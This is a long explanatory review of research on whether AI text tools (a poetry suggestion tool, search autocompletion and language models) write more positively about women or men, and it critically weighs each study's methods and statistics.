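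The rewritten lines then went into the training pairs. In one original pair, "by the path an indian sat" comes before "then i cried and ran away", which the style transfer program changed to "then i sing that human delight". In the new training data, the cheerful line is the right answer and the original is a wrong one, so training raises the cheerful line's score and lowers the sad line's.

Sheng and Uthus did this for every pair in which a mention of a group came before a negative line. In early experiments, this seemed to have no overall effect, probably because there were only about 2,000 such pairs. So they also did the same for a random half of the other 41,000 or so negative lines. As a result, about nine in ten of the changed pairs don't mention a group.

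The remedy reduces negative suggestions for everyone. Sheng and Uthus chose not to equalize sentiment scores between groups, because two groups could receive equally positive suggestions and still face different stereotypes.

### How much did the remedy change?

The raters saw the two sets of ten suggestions side by side and judged which set was more positive and which they would be more likely to use in a poem. On both scales, 3 means no difference and higher numbers favour the retrained tool. The raters also rated how relevant each set was to the prompt.

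| Measure | Scale | People | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's average, original tool | −1 to +1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Classifier's average, retrained tool | −1 to +1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Raters' comparison of sentiment | 1 to 5, 3 = no change | 3.02 | 3.08 |
| Raters' comparison of usability | 1 to 5, 3 = no change | 2.93 | 2.73 |
| Change in relevance | −4 to +4, 0 = no change | −0.12 | −0.18 |

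A rise of 0.05 for people equals two or three neutral lines out of 50 turning positive. If all 50 prompts are treated as independent, the rise is about twice its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance alone), so it is probably real, but only barely. The evidence is weaker than that because the singular and plural of the same group are hardly independent. Chance could easily explain the rise of 0.02 for animals.

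The raters barely noticed a difference. Their average rating for people was 3.02, where 3 means no change. Sheng and Uthus describe this as suggesting a slight increase, but a difference of 0.02 is weak evidence of one. If the ratings for single prompts typically lay half a point from the average, chance would move an average over 50 prompts by about 0.07, more than three times the reported change. The raters also saw a larger improvement for animals than for people, the reverse of the classifier's result.

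The loss in quality was also small. For people, the retrained tool's suggestions were very slightly less usable and relevant, and for animals, usability fell by about a quarter of a point.

Raters tended to find more positive sets of suggestions more usable, and this correlation was stronger for prompts about people (0.68) than for prompts about animals (0.39), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Sheng and Uthus suggest that raters may identify more with people, but with only two raters, the difference could also reflect personal taste.

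The remedy did not shrink the differences between groups. The standard deviation for people was 0.12 before the remedy and 0.13 after it, as one would expect from a change that makes all suggestions slightly more positive. A user who got more negative lines for one group than for another would probably still have got them afterwards.

The remedy nevertheless went into a public product, Google's Verse by Verse, which had recently launched when The Star's *AI-powered muse helps you compose poetry inspired by classic American poets* (2020) covered it in December 2020. Uthus and colleagues (2021) explain that they treated the tool's training pairs in much the same way but replaced the rewriting program with a newer one, TextSETTR, which was better at changing tone while keeping the text fluent. They used ten positive and ten negative examples, such as "She delights me" and "She annoys me", to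 set the direction of the change.

A better rewriting program might well have produced a larger effect. But Uthus and colleagues report no sentiment scores for the finished tool, with or without the remedy, so the figures from the 2020 study describe the tool's predecessor. Google's *How It Works*, which explains its language experiments, warns users that the demos can reflect human biases.

### Did it favour women or men?

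The study contains two small comparisons between women and men. One is an introductory example with five suggestions for "The women" and five for "The men", marked as positive, negative or neutral. The other appears with the results and gives ten suggestions for "The woman" and ten for "The man", each labelled by the classifier. Counting the original tool's labels gives this:

| Prompt | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Average |
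|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The women" | 0 | 2 | 3 | −0.6 |
| "The men" | 2 | 3 | 0 | +0.4 |
| "The woman" | 5 | 4 | 1 | +0.4 |
| "The man" | 1 | 6 | 3 | −0.2 |

With plural prompts, the suggested text is more positive for men by 1.0 in sentiment score, but with singular prompts it is more positive for women by 0.6. A reader who saw only the introduction would conclude that the tool suggests more negative text about women, the opposite of what they would conclude from the later example alone.

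Neither gap is good evidence about gender, though both look large beside the overall averages of around 0.01, because each comes from a single pair of prompts. The tool is a retriever, so the ten lines for a prompt all come from the same search and tend to resemble one another. Three of the lines for "The woman" begin "Fate is life of", and all three count as positive. Two more are the same line about a belt and tea with different punctuation. "The man" has both "Burns up every atom on his tongue" and a nearly identical line with "him", and both count as negative. If lines that share most of their words are counted only once, seven are left on each side, the averages become +0.29 and −0.14, and the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.43.

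The labels are also uncertain. At the classifier's test accuracy, about three of the 20 would be wrong, and changing one label from negative to positive changes the average score of ten lines by 0.2. The classifier labelled "Uplifted than a manly me slain her strong" as positive, and it's hard to say whether that is correct.

Human raters compared the original and retrained tools on the same prompt, but never compared women with men, so their ratings don't settle the question. They rated the change in sentiment 4.0 for "The woman", meaning that the retrained tool was clearly more positive, and 3.0 for "The man", meaning no change. The classifier's labels show nearly the reverse. "The woman" has five positive lines both before and after retraining, while the average for "The man" rises from −0.2 to +0.1. Sheng and Uthus acknowledge the mismatch and consider both kinds of score useful, but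 ten lines are too few to show which method is right.

The study could have given a better answer by comparing the average sentiment scores for female and male terms. Its prompts include six counterfactual pairs for gender: woman and man, girl and boy, and latina and latino, each in the singular and the plural. The classifier had already scored 50 suggestions for every prompt. However, if these prompts vary as much as the other groups do, the standard error of the gap between the averages would be about 0.07, so only a gap of roughly 0.14 or more would stand out clearly from chance.

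### Search suggestions as a comparison

The closest other evidence comes from search engines. Autocompletion, which suggests ways to finish a query as someone types, is also a form of retrieval. Google explains on its blog that its predictions reflect searches people have already made, so the suggestions are drawn from other people's queries, filtered by the company.

Much of this research uses one template. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, entered "Why are [group] so" into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and recorded the adjectives the search engines suggested, such as "strict" for Asian parents. They ended up with about 2,000 stereotypes about 274 groups. They removed neutral statements that didn't express a stereotype, so their collection can't show how negative the suggestions were on average.

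Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) scored the suggestions in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*. In November 2023 they ran the template for 146 groups on Google and, in Chinese, on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine. They had GPT-4 label each completed question as positive, neutral or negative. More than half were negative in almost every category on both engines, with the highest rates for age and gender. Google's suggestions for "females" included "emotional", "materialistic" and "immature".

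Liu and colleagues' results don't show whether the suggestions are more negative for women or for men. The gender category contains 23 groups, including women, men, girls and boys, but the paper reports only the total for the category. A high rate of negative suggestions for "gender" could mean that the engines produce negative suggestions about women, about men or about both.

The template is also more likely to be completed with a complaint, because people seldom ask a search engine why a group is pleasant. The poetry study used animals as a comparison. An audit that also included "Why are dogs so" would give some idea of how much of the negativity comes from the wording of the question.

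Moderation also makes the scores harder to interpret. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Google returned nothing for any of the seven sexual-orientation groups. The researchers left 53% of the suggestions it did return unscored because they no longer matched the template or the group. If a company blocks the worst suggestions about one group but not another, the first group's average will look better, even if people's searches about the two were equally hostile.

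Search engines appear to moderate suggestions about gender less than those about most other categories. In *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (2023), Alina Leidinger and Richard Rogers found that Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo moderated suggestions about age and gender less than those about religion or sexual orientation, and that the less moderated categories contained negative and derogatory results. Their slides for a later talk, *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?* (2023), include unflattering examples for both sexes, such as "sensitive" and "controlling" for women and "shallow" and "self-absorbed" for men. The two pairs come from different search engines, so they don't show whether one engine treats women and men differently.

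Search suggestions can stereotype people without insulting them. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) collected 20 gender-biased statements from Google's Spanish autocompletion, including that men suppress their feelings and that men need to have sexual relations. They asked 122 people how far they agreed with these statements and with 20 factual ones about gender. On a scale from 1 to 5, the typical answer was 3 for the biased statements, meaning neither agreement nor disagreement, and 4 for the factual ones. Telling people that some of the material came from AI did not significantly change their agreement. The study did not score sentiment, and it cannot show how often such suggestions appear because the researchers chose the statements for their bias.

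Other audits use the names of real people and examine the topics of the suggestions. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, started with the names of 55 German politicians, 35 of them men. They collected Google's suggestions for each name alone and for each name followed by each letter of the alphabet. They then entered the suggestions as new searches, up to eight levels deep. This produced 21,407 suggestions in two days, whereas one search per name would have returned at most 550.

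Haak and Schaer sorted the suggestions into political, location and personal topics. Women's names drew relatively more political suggestions and fewer location suggestions, such as addresses and cities. Gender accounted for about 7% of the variation between politicians in political suggestions and 10% in location suggestions. They detected no gender difference in personal suggestions.

These effects could easily be due to chance. The result for political topics only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Haak and Schaer tested several traits, including party and office, against several outcomes. With that many tests, one or two would probably pass by luck. The women and men on the list also differed in more than gender, since they had held different offices and were in the news for different reasons.

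## Do text generators write more positively about women or about men?

Text generators tend to write slightly more positively about women than about men. In most tests that report which gender gets the more positive text, the gap is at most about 4% of the scoring scale. A few tests show no gap or a gap in men's favour. Much of this evidence comes from texts that few people would call creative, such as continuations of encyclopedia sentences.

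Two early studies leave the question open. Huang and colleagues measured how much sentiment differed between text generated for female and male names, but not which was more positive. Sheng and colleagues found that GPT-2 wrote more positively about women on some topics and about men on others.

### Sentences about actors

BOLD, a set of sentence openings that Inspect Evals now offers as a test, comes from a 2021 paper of the same name by Dhamala, Sun and colleagues. Its gender section has 3,204 openings from Wikipedia articles about male and female actors. The researchers used only one profession so that differences between professions, such as soldiers and nurses, wouldn't be mistaken for differences between men and women.

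The language models GPT-2, BERT and CTRL completed the openings. CTRL, which can imitate different kinds of source, wrote one version in the style of Wikipedia and two in the style of Reddit forums. Dhamala and colleagues also scored the original Wikipedia sentences. They replaced each actor's name with "Person" before scoring so that the name itself could not affect the result.

VADER rated 4.7% of the texts about women as negative, compared with 6.9% of those about men, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The shares rated positive were closer, at 17.8% for women and 17.0% for men, and chance could easily explain that difference. More than three-quarters of all the texts were neutral.

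A separate measure of emotion gave a similar result. Texts about men more often expressed anger, sadness, fear and disgust, whichever model wrote them. The gap for fear ranged from 1.0 percentage point in GPT-2's texts to 4.2 points in one of CTRL's Reddit styles.

The original Wikipedia sentences had the same slant, with a gap of 1.9 points for fear. Since the openings aren't counterfactual pairs, the slant may come from differences in the actors' careers. If male actors appear in more war and crime films, for example, a model could write more grimly about them without responding to their gender.

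Men scored better than women on regard, which measures how favourably a text presents the person. Of GPT-2's texts about men, 21.8% showed positive regard and 27.9% showed negative regard, compared with 18.6% and 33.0% of its texts about women. Men also had the larger share of positive regard in the other models' texts and in sentences from Wikipedia. The same collection of texts therefore favours women on tone and men on regard, so a study that used only one of these scores would have missed part of the result.

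### "They" and newer pronouns

*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* covers 22 models, from GPT-2 to Claude Sonnet 4, and 11 sets of pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and eight newer sets, such as "xe" and "ze", which some non-binary people use. The researchers took 200 sentence openings from web text, put each of the 11 pronouns into every opening, and had the models continue them. These texts aren't creative writing either. A classifier then gave each continuation a sentiment score from 0 to 1.

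The index reports sentiment neutrality, where 1 means that the pronoun made no difference to the score. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 0.83, and Zephyr, a small open model, did worst with 0.65. Newer models were often more neutral, but DeepSeek V3, from 2025, scored 0.68, about the same as GPT-2 at 0.69.

A neutrality of 0.83 corresponds to an average deviation of 0.17. Much of that deviation could be chance, because even two continuations of the same sentence would usually have different scores. If scores were scattered evenly between 0 and 1 for reasons unrelated to the pronoun, neutrality would be about 0.76. More than half of the 22 models scored lower than that, probably because their continuations tended to be strongly positive or strongly negative. Without a noise baseline, the index can't separate the effect of the pronoun from this variation.

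The published results also give examples rather than separate sentiment scores for "she", "he", "they" and the newer pronouns. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro continued a sentence about someone who was shocked by a police officer's notes. The notes were detailed and accurate when the pronoun was "he", but gave a skewed picture of the encounter when it was "co", one of the newer pronouns. The researchers found large differences of this kind in both directions and no consistent pattern across prompts.

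Even with separate scores, the results for the newer pronouns would be hard to interpret because models often fail to use them. The researchers separately tested whether each model kept using the pronoun it was given. The best models did so more than 90% of the time for "they", but rarely more than half the time for the newer pronouns. Many models switched to "he" or "she" instead. If a continuation switches from "xe" to "she", it is weak evidence of how the model treats people who use "xe". Some models also mistake an unfamiliar pronoun for an error. DeepSeek R1, which the researchers tested but left out of the ranking, wrote a long passage about whether "vi" was a person, a pronoun or a typing error.

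### Stories with a woman and a man

The best evidence on creative text comes from a test that puts a female and a male character in the same story. Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, gave six models 1,440 prompts that begin with a user who is writing a novel. Each prompt names the two characters, describes their relationship and situation, and asks for a short profile of each followed by a scene of about 500 words. In one prompt, two teammates at a programming contest disagree about a presentation. Half the scenes involve conflict and half cooperation. All six models can process images, and each prompt came with a picture of two people.

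To score the scenes, Xu and Wang used software to identify the grammatical subject of each sentence, and counted the sentence towards Emma or Noah if either was the subject. A classifier then labelled each sentence as positive or not, and they compared the shares of positive sentences for the two characters.

The table shows how many percentage points higher the share was for women. The first column of results is for the full test. For the second, the models received only the prompt's text, which is closest to how people use a writing tool. For the third, the picture was blank.

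| Model | With picture | Text only | Blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.0 | 0.9 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |

Four of the six models wrote positive sentences more often about women than about men in the full test, and all six did with text only. The gaps were largest for the two commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. A gap of 4 percentage points means about one extra positive sentence in every 25, which a reader of a single story would hardly notice.

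Phi-4 is the clearest exception. With a blank picture, its sentences about men were positive more often than its sentences about women, by 4.0 points. The reason isn't obvious. Janus-Pro's zero in the same column may not be a real result, since two other measures based on the same sentences are also exactly zero. Janus-Pro may have written too little that the software could use.

Xu and Wang don't give margins of error for these gaps, but another of their results allows a rough estimate. For four of the models, they also measured the difference between the two characters' shares in each story, regardless of which was higher. The average difference was about 26 points. If that is typical, chance would move the average of 1,440 stories by a little under one point. The gaps for Gemini and GPT-4o are well beyond that, and the gap for the larger Qwen model probably is too, but the smaller Qwen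 model's 1.3-point gap could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because the prompts reuse 288 situations with five pictures each.

The same comparison shows that most of the difference between two characters does not come from a general preference for women. The characters' shares of positive sentences differed by about 16 points on average when both were women and by about 17 when both were men, because one character has to start the quarrel or make the mistake. The difference was larger in mixed pairs, so gender does seem to affect how these models divide good and bad moments between two people. But across many stories, the man is portrayed more positively almost as often as the woman, so the average gap between women and men is a few points at most.

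The classifier might have rated sentences with female names more highly. Xu and Wang tested this by swapping the names and pronouns in the finished stories and scoring them again. If the classifier had been responding only to these words, the higher scores would have moved to the characters who were now women. Instead, they mostly stayed with the characters who had originally been women, and the average gap over the six models fell only from 1.8 to 1.6 points.

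The character profiles showed no such gap. On average, women and men had almost exactly the same balance of positive and negative personality words, although the profiles often used different kinds of praise for each.

### Who complains to whom

Characters in fiction can also speak, which makes it harder to decide whom a negative line is about. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for two lines of dialogue between a woman and a man, with either the woman or the man speaking first. They did this in six languages and also asked for dialogues between two women and between two men. Student volunteers sorted the results by topic. The dialogues only barely count as creative text, on the grounds that they are invented.

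The researchers did not calculate sentiment scores, but two of their topics have an obvious tone: complaints or conflicts, and expressions of affection or goodwill. This table gives the percentage of mixed dialogues on each.

| Language | Complaints, woman first | Complaints, man first | Affection, woman first | Affection, man first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| French | 14 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
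| Spanish | 32 | 6 | 8 | 28 |
| Chinese | 50 | 2 | 0 | 80 |
| Japanese | 6 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Korean | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

In English, dialogues opened by a woman were six times as likely to be complaints as those opened by a man. In one example, a woman complains that a man has forgotten her birthday again, and he apologises. The pattern was most extreme in Chinese, where four out of five dialogues opened by a man were affectionate. In Korean, complaints and affection were both rare, and affection was slightly more common when the woman spoke first.

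A sentiment score for each speaker's opening line would usually favour men. But the complaints are about men and the affection is for women, so the lines are more positive about women. Which group GPT-4 treats more favourably depends on whether the score is assigned to the speaker or to the person spoken about.

The complaints also depend on who is talking to whom. In English, Ding and colleagues found none when a woman spoke to another woman, and 42% of those dialogues were about careers or personal development. GPT-4 gave women gloomy lines when they were talking to men, rather than in general, which suggests that it was writing the man and woman as a couple.

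### Changing only the label

None of these tests completely isolates the effect of calling someone female or male. Creative prompts let the model invent different events, which then affect the tone. A recent study avoids this by fixing the facts in advance, although its texts are not creative.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied letters that explain a computer's decision to the person it affects. One of their four datasets describes students at two Portuguese schools. A program predicted which students were likely to fail, and the researchers imagined that the school would assign those students to remedial classes. They gave a language model each student's details and the three factors that most influenced the prediction, and the model wrote up to 250 words explaining the decision to the student.

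The researchers produced three versions of each letter. They included the student's real sex in the details for the first, left it out for the second, and changed it for the third while keeping everything else the same. In every case, they told the model that the prediction program had not used the student's sex.

They scored each letter using a list of positive and negative opinion words. The score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the total of the two. It ranges from −1, when all the opinion words are negative, to +1, when all are positive.

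GPT-4.1's letters to girls had an average tone score of 0.44, compared with 0.37 for its letters to boys. When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys, their average fell to 0.36, about the same as the real boys' average. The gap disappeared when the researchers withheld the student's sex from the model. These comparisons are strong evidence that the label caused the difference. GPT-4.1 also ran at its least random setting, so its letters varied little by chance.

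The effect is small. A score of 0.44 means 72% of the opinion words in a letter are positive, and 0.36 means 68% are. Relabelling a girl as a boy therefore turned about one opinion word in 25 from positive to negative. The letters didn't mention the student's sex, so a boy who received one would have no reason to suspect that his sex had affected the wording.

This was the only case in the study in which changing a person's sex significantly changed the tone. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five models on four sets of data, which also covered loans, promotions and admission to law school. Relabelling boys as girls had no significant effect, perhaps because the sample had only 40 boys. The researchers corrected for multiple tests only within each combination of model and data, so one clear result out of about 40 such tests is less convincing than it would be from a single test.

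One result went in the opposite direction. Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, wrote more negatively about women's loan applications (scoring 0.03) than about men's (0.12). The label can't be the cause, because this happened when the women's applications were labelled as men's. Women in the sample more often had an overdrawn bank account, which the model described harshly, but that explains only part of the gap.

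### The gaps on a common scale

Gaps measured on different scales can be roughly compared as percentages of each scale's full range. The opinion-word score runs from −1 to +1, a range of 2, so the drop of 0.08 for relabelled girls is 4% of the scale. If each negative text in BOLD counts as −1, each neutral one as 0 and each positive one as +1, texts about women average 0.13 and texts about men 0.10, a gap of about 1.5%.

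| Test | Creative? | More positive for | Gap, % of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhamala and colleagues, all texts | No | Women | 1.5 |
| Xu and Wang, text only, six models | Yes | Women | 0.3 to 5.0 |
| Xu and Wang, Phi-4 with blank picture | Yes | Men | 4.0 |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues, GPT-4.1, girls relabelled as boys | No | Girls | 4 |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues, Ministral 14B, loan applications | No | Men | 4.5 |
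| Ding and colleagues, GPT-4, English | Barely | Dialogues a man opens | 24 |

The last figure counts each complaint as −1, each expression of affection as +1 and everything else as 0. It is so much larger partly because the text is only two lines long, so its topic determines its tone. The neutrality scores for pronouns are missing because they can't be turned into a gap between women and men.

Readers may not notice two gaps equally just because the percentages are the same. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the scores is a better measure, because it shows how large the gap is compared with the usual differences between texts. For BOLD, the result calculated from its percentages is about 0.06. As a rule of thumb, psychologists consider even an effect of 0.2 small. The other studies don't publish the spread of their sentiment scores.

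None of these studies scored poems or song lyrics. The poetry tool's conflicting examples are a poor substitute for such scores, and the tool retrieves text rather than generating it.

### Are women "wonderful" to language models?

The "women are wonderful" effect, which Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic described in the 1990s, is a similar tendency in humans to rate women more favourably than men as people. It mostly concerns social and moral qualities such as kindness, and it can exist alongside the belief that men are more competent or better suited to lead.

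In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in models' moral judgements. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the poster's gender and the other person's (woman or man). Four other models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1 70B, then judged whether the poster was at fault.

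Switching a person's gender changed the verdict in 5% to 19% of comparisons, depending on the model. Between 64% and 73% of those changes favoured the woman. If gender had no consistent effect, about 50% would.

Models were more lenient when the person asking was a woman, with odds of blame 9% to 52% lower, and harsher when the other person was a woman, with odds 2.7 to 9.2 times as high. Verdicts changed less than these figures might suggest because most posts were not close calls. Across all comparisons, the net shift in women's favour was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

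In many of the posts, the two people were a couple, so changing one person's gender also changed whether the couple was gay or straight. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with 6,855 posts about other relationships, such as friends and relatives. All four models still blamed the person asking more often when the other person was a woman, and the leniency towards women who asked remained clear in three of the four.

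The same explanation might apply to the sentiment gaps. Most of them favour women, and the explanation fits GPT-4's dialogues well, where women receive affection and men receive complaints. A model that tends to treat the woman in a conflict as the more reasonable person could easily give her more of the positive sentences in a story.

But text can favour someone without being cheerful. In one post, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models accepted his decision as reasonable when the partner was a man, but when the partner was a woman, three of them blamed him, and one called his refusal inconsiderate. Taking the woman's side made the text more negative. A story in which someone treats a woman badly could be gloomier for the same reason, even though the text is sympathetic to her.

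The letters about decisions don't fit a general preference for women well either. Such a preference should have made letters less positive whenever a man replaced a woman in the prompt, including letters about loans, jobs and law school. The letters became clearly less positive only when a schoolboy replaced a schoolgirl. Van den Bulck and colleagues suggest instead that the tone drops for groups that people expect to do badly in a particular setting, such as boys at school. That explains the result for students, but it also implies that women should have received less positive letters in any setting where people expect them to do worse, and the study found no such effect of the female label.

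The "women are wonderful" effect may therefore contribute to the gap in stories, but it doesn't explain the results as a whole. The evidence for this preference in models also comes from different models than the evidence on tone. A direct test would be to have one model write about and judge the same conflicts, and then to score its sentences about each person separately from its sentences about what happened to them.

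## What differences does a sentiment score miss?

One bedtime story might describe a girl as kind, gentle and loyal, and another might describe a boy as brave, clever and strong. A word list that counts all six adjectives as positive gives both stories the highest possible score, so the sentiment gap is zero. But the stories praise the girl for how she treats other people and the boy for what he can do. A tool could divide its praise this way in every story without affecting its sentiment scores.

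### Regard

Sentiment tools can also miss an insult. In 2019, Sheng and colleagues tried two popular ones on the sentence "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", where XYZ stands for any group of people. Both rated it neutral. The wording is unemotional, but the job it describes damages XYZ's reputation.

Sheng and colleagues introduced regard, which measures how a text affects most people's opinion of the person or group in it. Regard and sentiment can have opposite signs. For example, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but lowers the reader's opinion of XYZ.

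Under the instructions to raters, regard for a person changes only when a sentence gives new information about that person's own characteristics. "XYZ was fired" usually lowers regard because it suggests that XYZ did something wrong, whereas "XYZ was laid off" usually doesn't. Being murdered by a neighbour doesn't change regard for the victim. Working as a doctor raises regard, working as a waitress has no effect, and working as an escort lowers it, so the measure depends on how society ranks jobs. This makes it useful for detecting bias. If a tool made men doctors and women waitresses, their sentiment scores might not differ, but men would score higher on regard.

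To test how well sentiment can serve as a proxy for regard, Sheng and colleagues had language models complete ten sentence openings about women, men and four other groups. Five openings were about respect, such as "The woman was known for", and five were about jobs, such as "The woman worked as". For each opening and group, the researchers picked three completions that VADER scored as positive and three it scored as negative, 360 in all. They replaced the group's name with "XYZ" so that it couldn't influence the three people who then rated each sentence for sentiment and regard.

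The table shows the correlations for the 302 sentences that remained after the researchers dropped those with mixed or unclear ratings.

| Comparison | Respect | Jobs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Human ratings of sentiment and regard nearly match for descriptions of respect, which tend to contain adjectives that determine both. They differ more for jobs, because a sentence can use neutral words to name a job that most people look down on. VADER scores match regard less closely than human sentiment ratings do, with a correlation of only 0.54 for jobs. The correlations would probably be lower for a tool's ordinary output, because the researchers left out sentences that VADER scored as neutral.

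Sheng and colleagues then trained a version of BERT to rate regard and applied it to 500 GPT-2 continuations for each group and type of opening. Men had more negative associations than women in the continuations about respect, but women had more in those about jobs, where "prostitute" came up frequently. Someone who tested only one type of opening would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

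The gaps in negative scores between groups were also larger for regard than for sentiment, so a sentiment score alone may understate the bias. The size of this difference is uncertain because the regard classifier was trained on only 212 sentences and was right a little under 80% of the time. But the two measures also gave different results for the later BOLD texts about actors.

Regard misses some differences too. The raters had a separate category for sentences that many people would see as favourable and many others as unfavourable, such as descriptions of a person who was "aggressive in defending her policies and always got what she wanted" or "an accommodating person who does what others tell him to". Sheng and colleagues left this category out of their analysis, but gender stereotypes are largely about such traits. Detecting these stereotypes requires a measure that records which traits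 a text mentions, whether or not readers approve of them.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Psychologists often group people's traits into agency, which covers ability, assertion and achievement, and communion, which covers warmth, care and relationships. Both kinds are mostly desirable, so replacing one with the other can leave a text just as positive.

*Once Upon a Bias*, the 2026 study of bedtime stories, tested this swap on a large scale. Muthukumarana and colleagues requested five stories of 100 to 200 words for every combination of model, country, storyteller and child. After they removed refusals and failed outputs, 62,873 stories remained. They counted words from existing dictionaries of agency, communion and related traits, ignoring words that followed a negation.

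The table gives matches per 1,000 words. The last column is adjusted for the model, country and storyteller, so it differs slightly from a direct comparison of the two rates.

| Type of word | For daughters | For sons | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
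| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.7 | 31.2 | +1.7% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

These differences are small within any one story. The totals imply an average length of about 185 words, with roughly 6.0 agency words in a daughter's story and 6.5 in a son's, and about 9.2 and 8.6 communion words. Both children get stories with more words about warmth than about assertion, and a parent who read one of each would be unlikely to notice the slant. If it matters, it would be through repetition across many stories and families.

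The slant is consistent across models, countries and storytellers. The ratio of agency to communion words was higher for sons in 15 of the 16 models, and the other, Llama 3.2 1B, produced too few usable stories to judge. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 49%, and only for Mistral 7B could it easily be due to chance. With all models combined, sons' stories had more agency words and fewer communion words than daughters' for each of the 35 countries and 12 storytellers, but the size of the difference varied. Sons got 16% more agency words than daughters when the family came from Iran, but almost the same number when it came from the Philippines.

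Models produced the slant in different ways. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters but 6% fewer communion words for sons. Google's Gemma 3 12B used 10% more agency words for sons and almost the same number of communion words for both. The storyteller's gender had little effect on either kind of word, but it did affect sociability words. These were 22% less frequent for sons than for daughters when the father told the story and 9% less frequent when the grandmother did.

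Muthukumarana and colleagues did not score sentiment, so their results don't show that sons' and daughters' stories were equally cheerful. Words for immorality were 19% more frequent in sons' stories, which may mean more villains or more misbehaviour, and possibly a slightly darker tone. The counts also cover every character in a story, so they don't separate the hero's traits from those of other characters, and a daughter's story could be about a boy.

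### Do the word counts match what people read?

Three people read 50 pairs of these stories, each pair from the same model, country and storyteller. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated which story put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, work and family. They agreed fairly well. The researchers then checked whether the story rated higher in a quality also had more of the matching words.

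The correlation between the judgements and the word counts was 0.67 for communion, which is good for a method this crude. The correlations for agency (0.25), family (0.12) and ability (0.04) were much weaker, and all three could be due to chance. The dictionary for work had too few matches to test.

A word count could miss ability that a story shows through action, such as when a girl works out how to free a trapped fox but is never called clever. The agency result shows a difference in vocabulary, but the human check gives little support for reading it as a difference in what the characters do. The communion result is reasonable evidence that the stories themselves differ in warmth. Comparing the balance between agency and communion gave an intermediate correlation of 0.49.

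Using another language model as the reader didn't solve the problem, because GPT Astra-6's scores for the same 50 pairs agreed only weakly with the human scores.

Muthukumarana and colleagues also tried to change the stories by altering a model's internal calculations. Llama 3.2 3B represents text as long lists of numbers, one for each word at each of its 28 layers. A simple classifier could identify whether the story was for a daughter or a son from the list for the prompt's last word, with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers copied that list from a daughter's prompt into a son's, and vice versa, at one of three layers. For comparison, they made random changes of the same size.

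If those numbers controlled the slant, swapping them should have made a son's story more like a daughter's. None of the 12 comparisons showed a larger effect than the random changes did. Without any swap, this model's stories for sons had 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per 1,000 than its stories for daughters. Given the margins of error, the swap could have closed at most about a fifth of the communion gap and about half of the agency gap.

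Changing the word for the child's gender in the prompt did change the stories, so gender had some influence despite the failure. One likely reason for the failure is that the researchers replaced the numbers for only the last word. The word for the child's gender was still in the prompt, and the model could use it again as it wrote each new word.

### Commands and suggestions

Texts can also differ in how forcefully they address the reader. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, argues that tests based on sentiment overlook this. She had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write short messages about energy and climate change for women, men and people of different ages. The messages aren't creative writing, but like the bedtime stories, they are written for an audience of a given gender.

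Her persuasion score is the sum of three parts. The first compares verbs that show a person in control with verbs that don't. The second measures certainty by comparing confident words such as "will" and "must" with cautious ones such as "might" and "could", so a message with four confident words and one cautious word scores (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. The third adds 0.1 for each command. "You must act now for a brighter future" and "You could help create a brighter future" might be equally positive, but the first would score much higher on persuasion.

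All three models tended to write more assertively to men and more warmly and cautiously to women. In Islam's tests, the differences grew when the prompt also included a theme and a region, as it would in a real campaign. Users of creative tools also give more detail than "write a story for my son", so testing with bare prompts might understate the bias in the responses they actually get.

### Topics, settings and power

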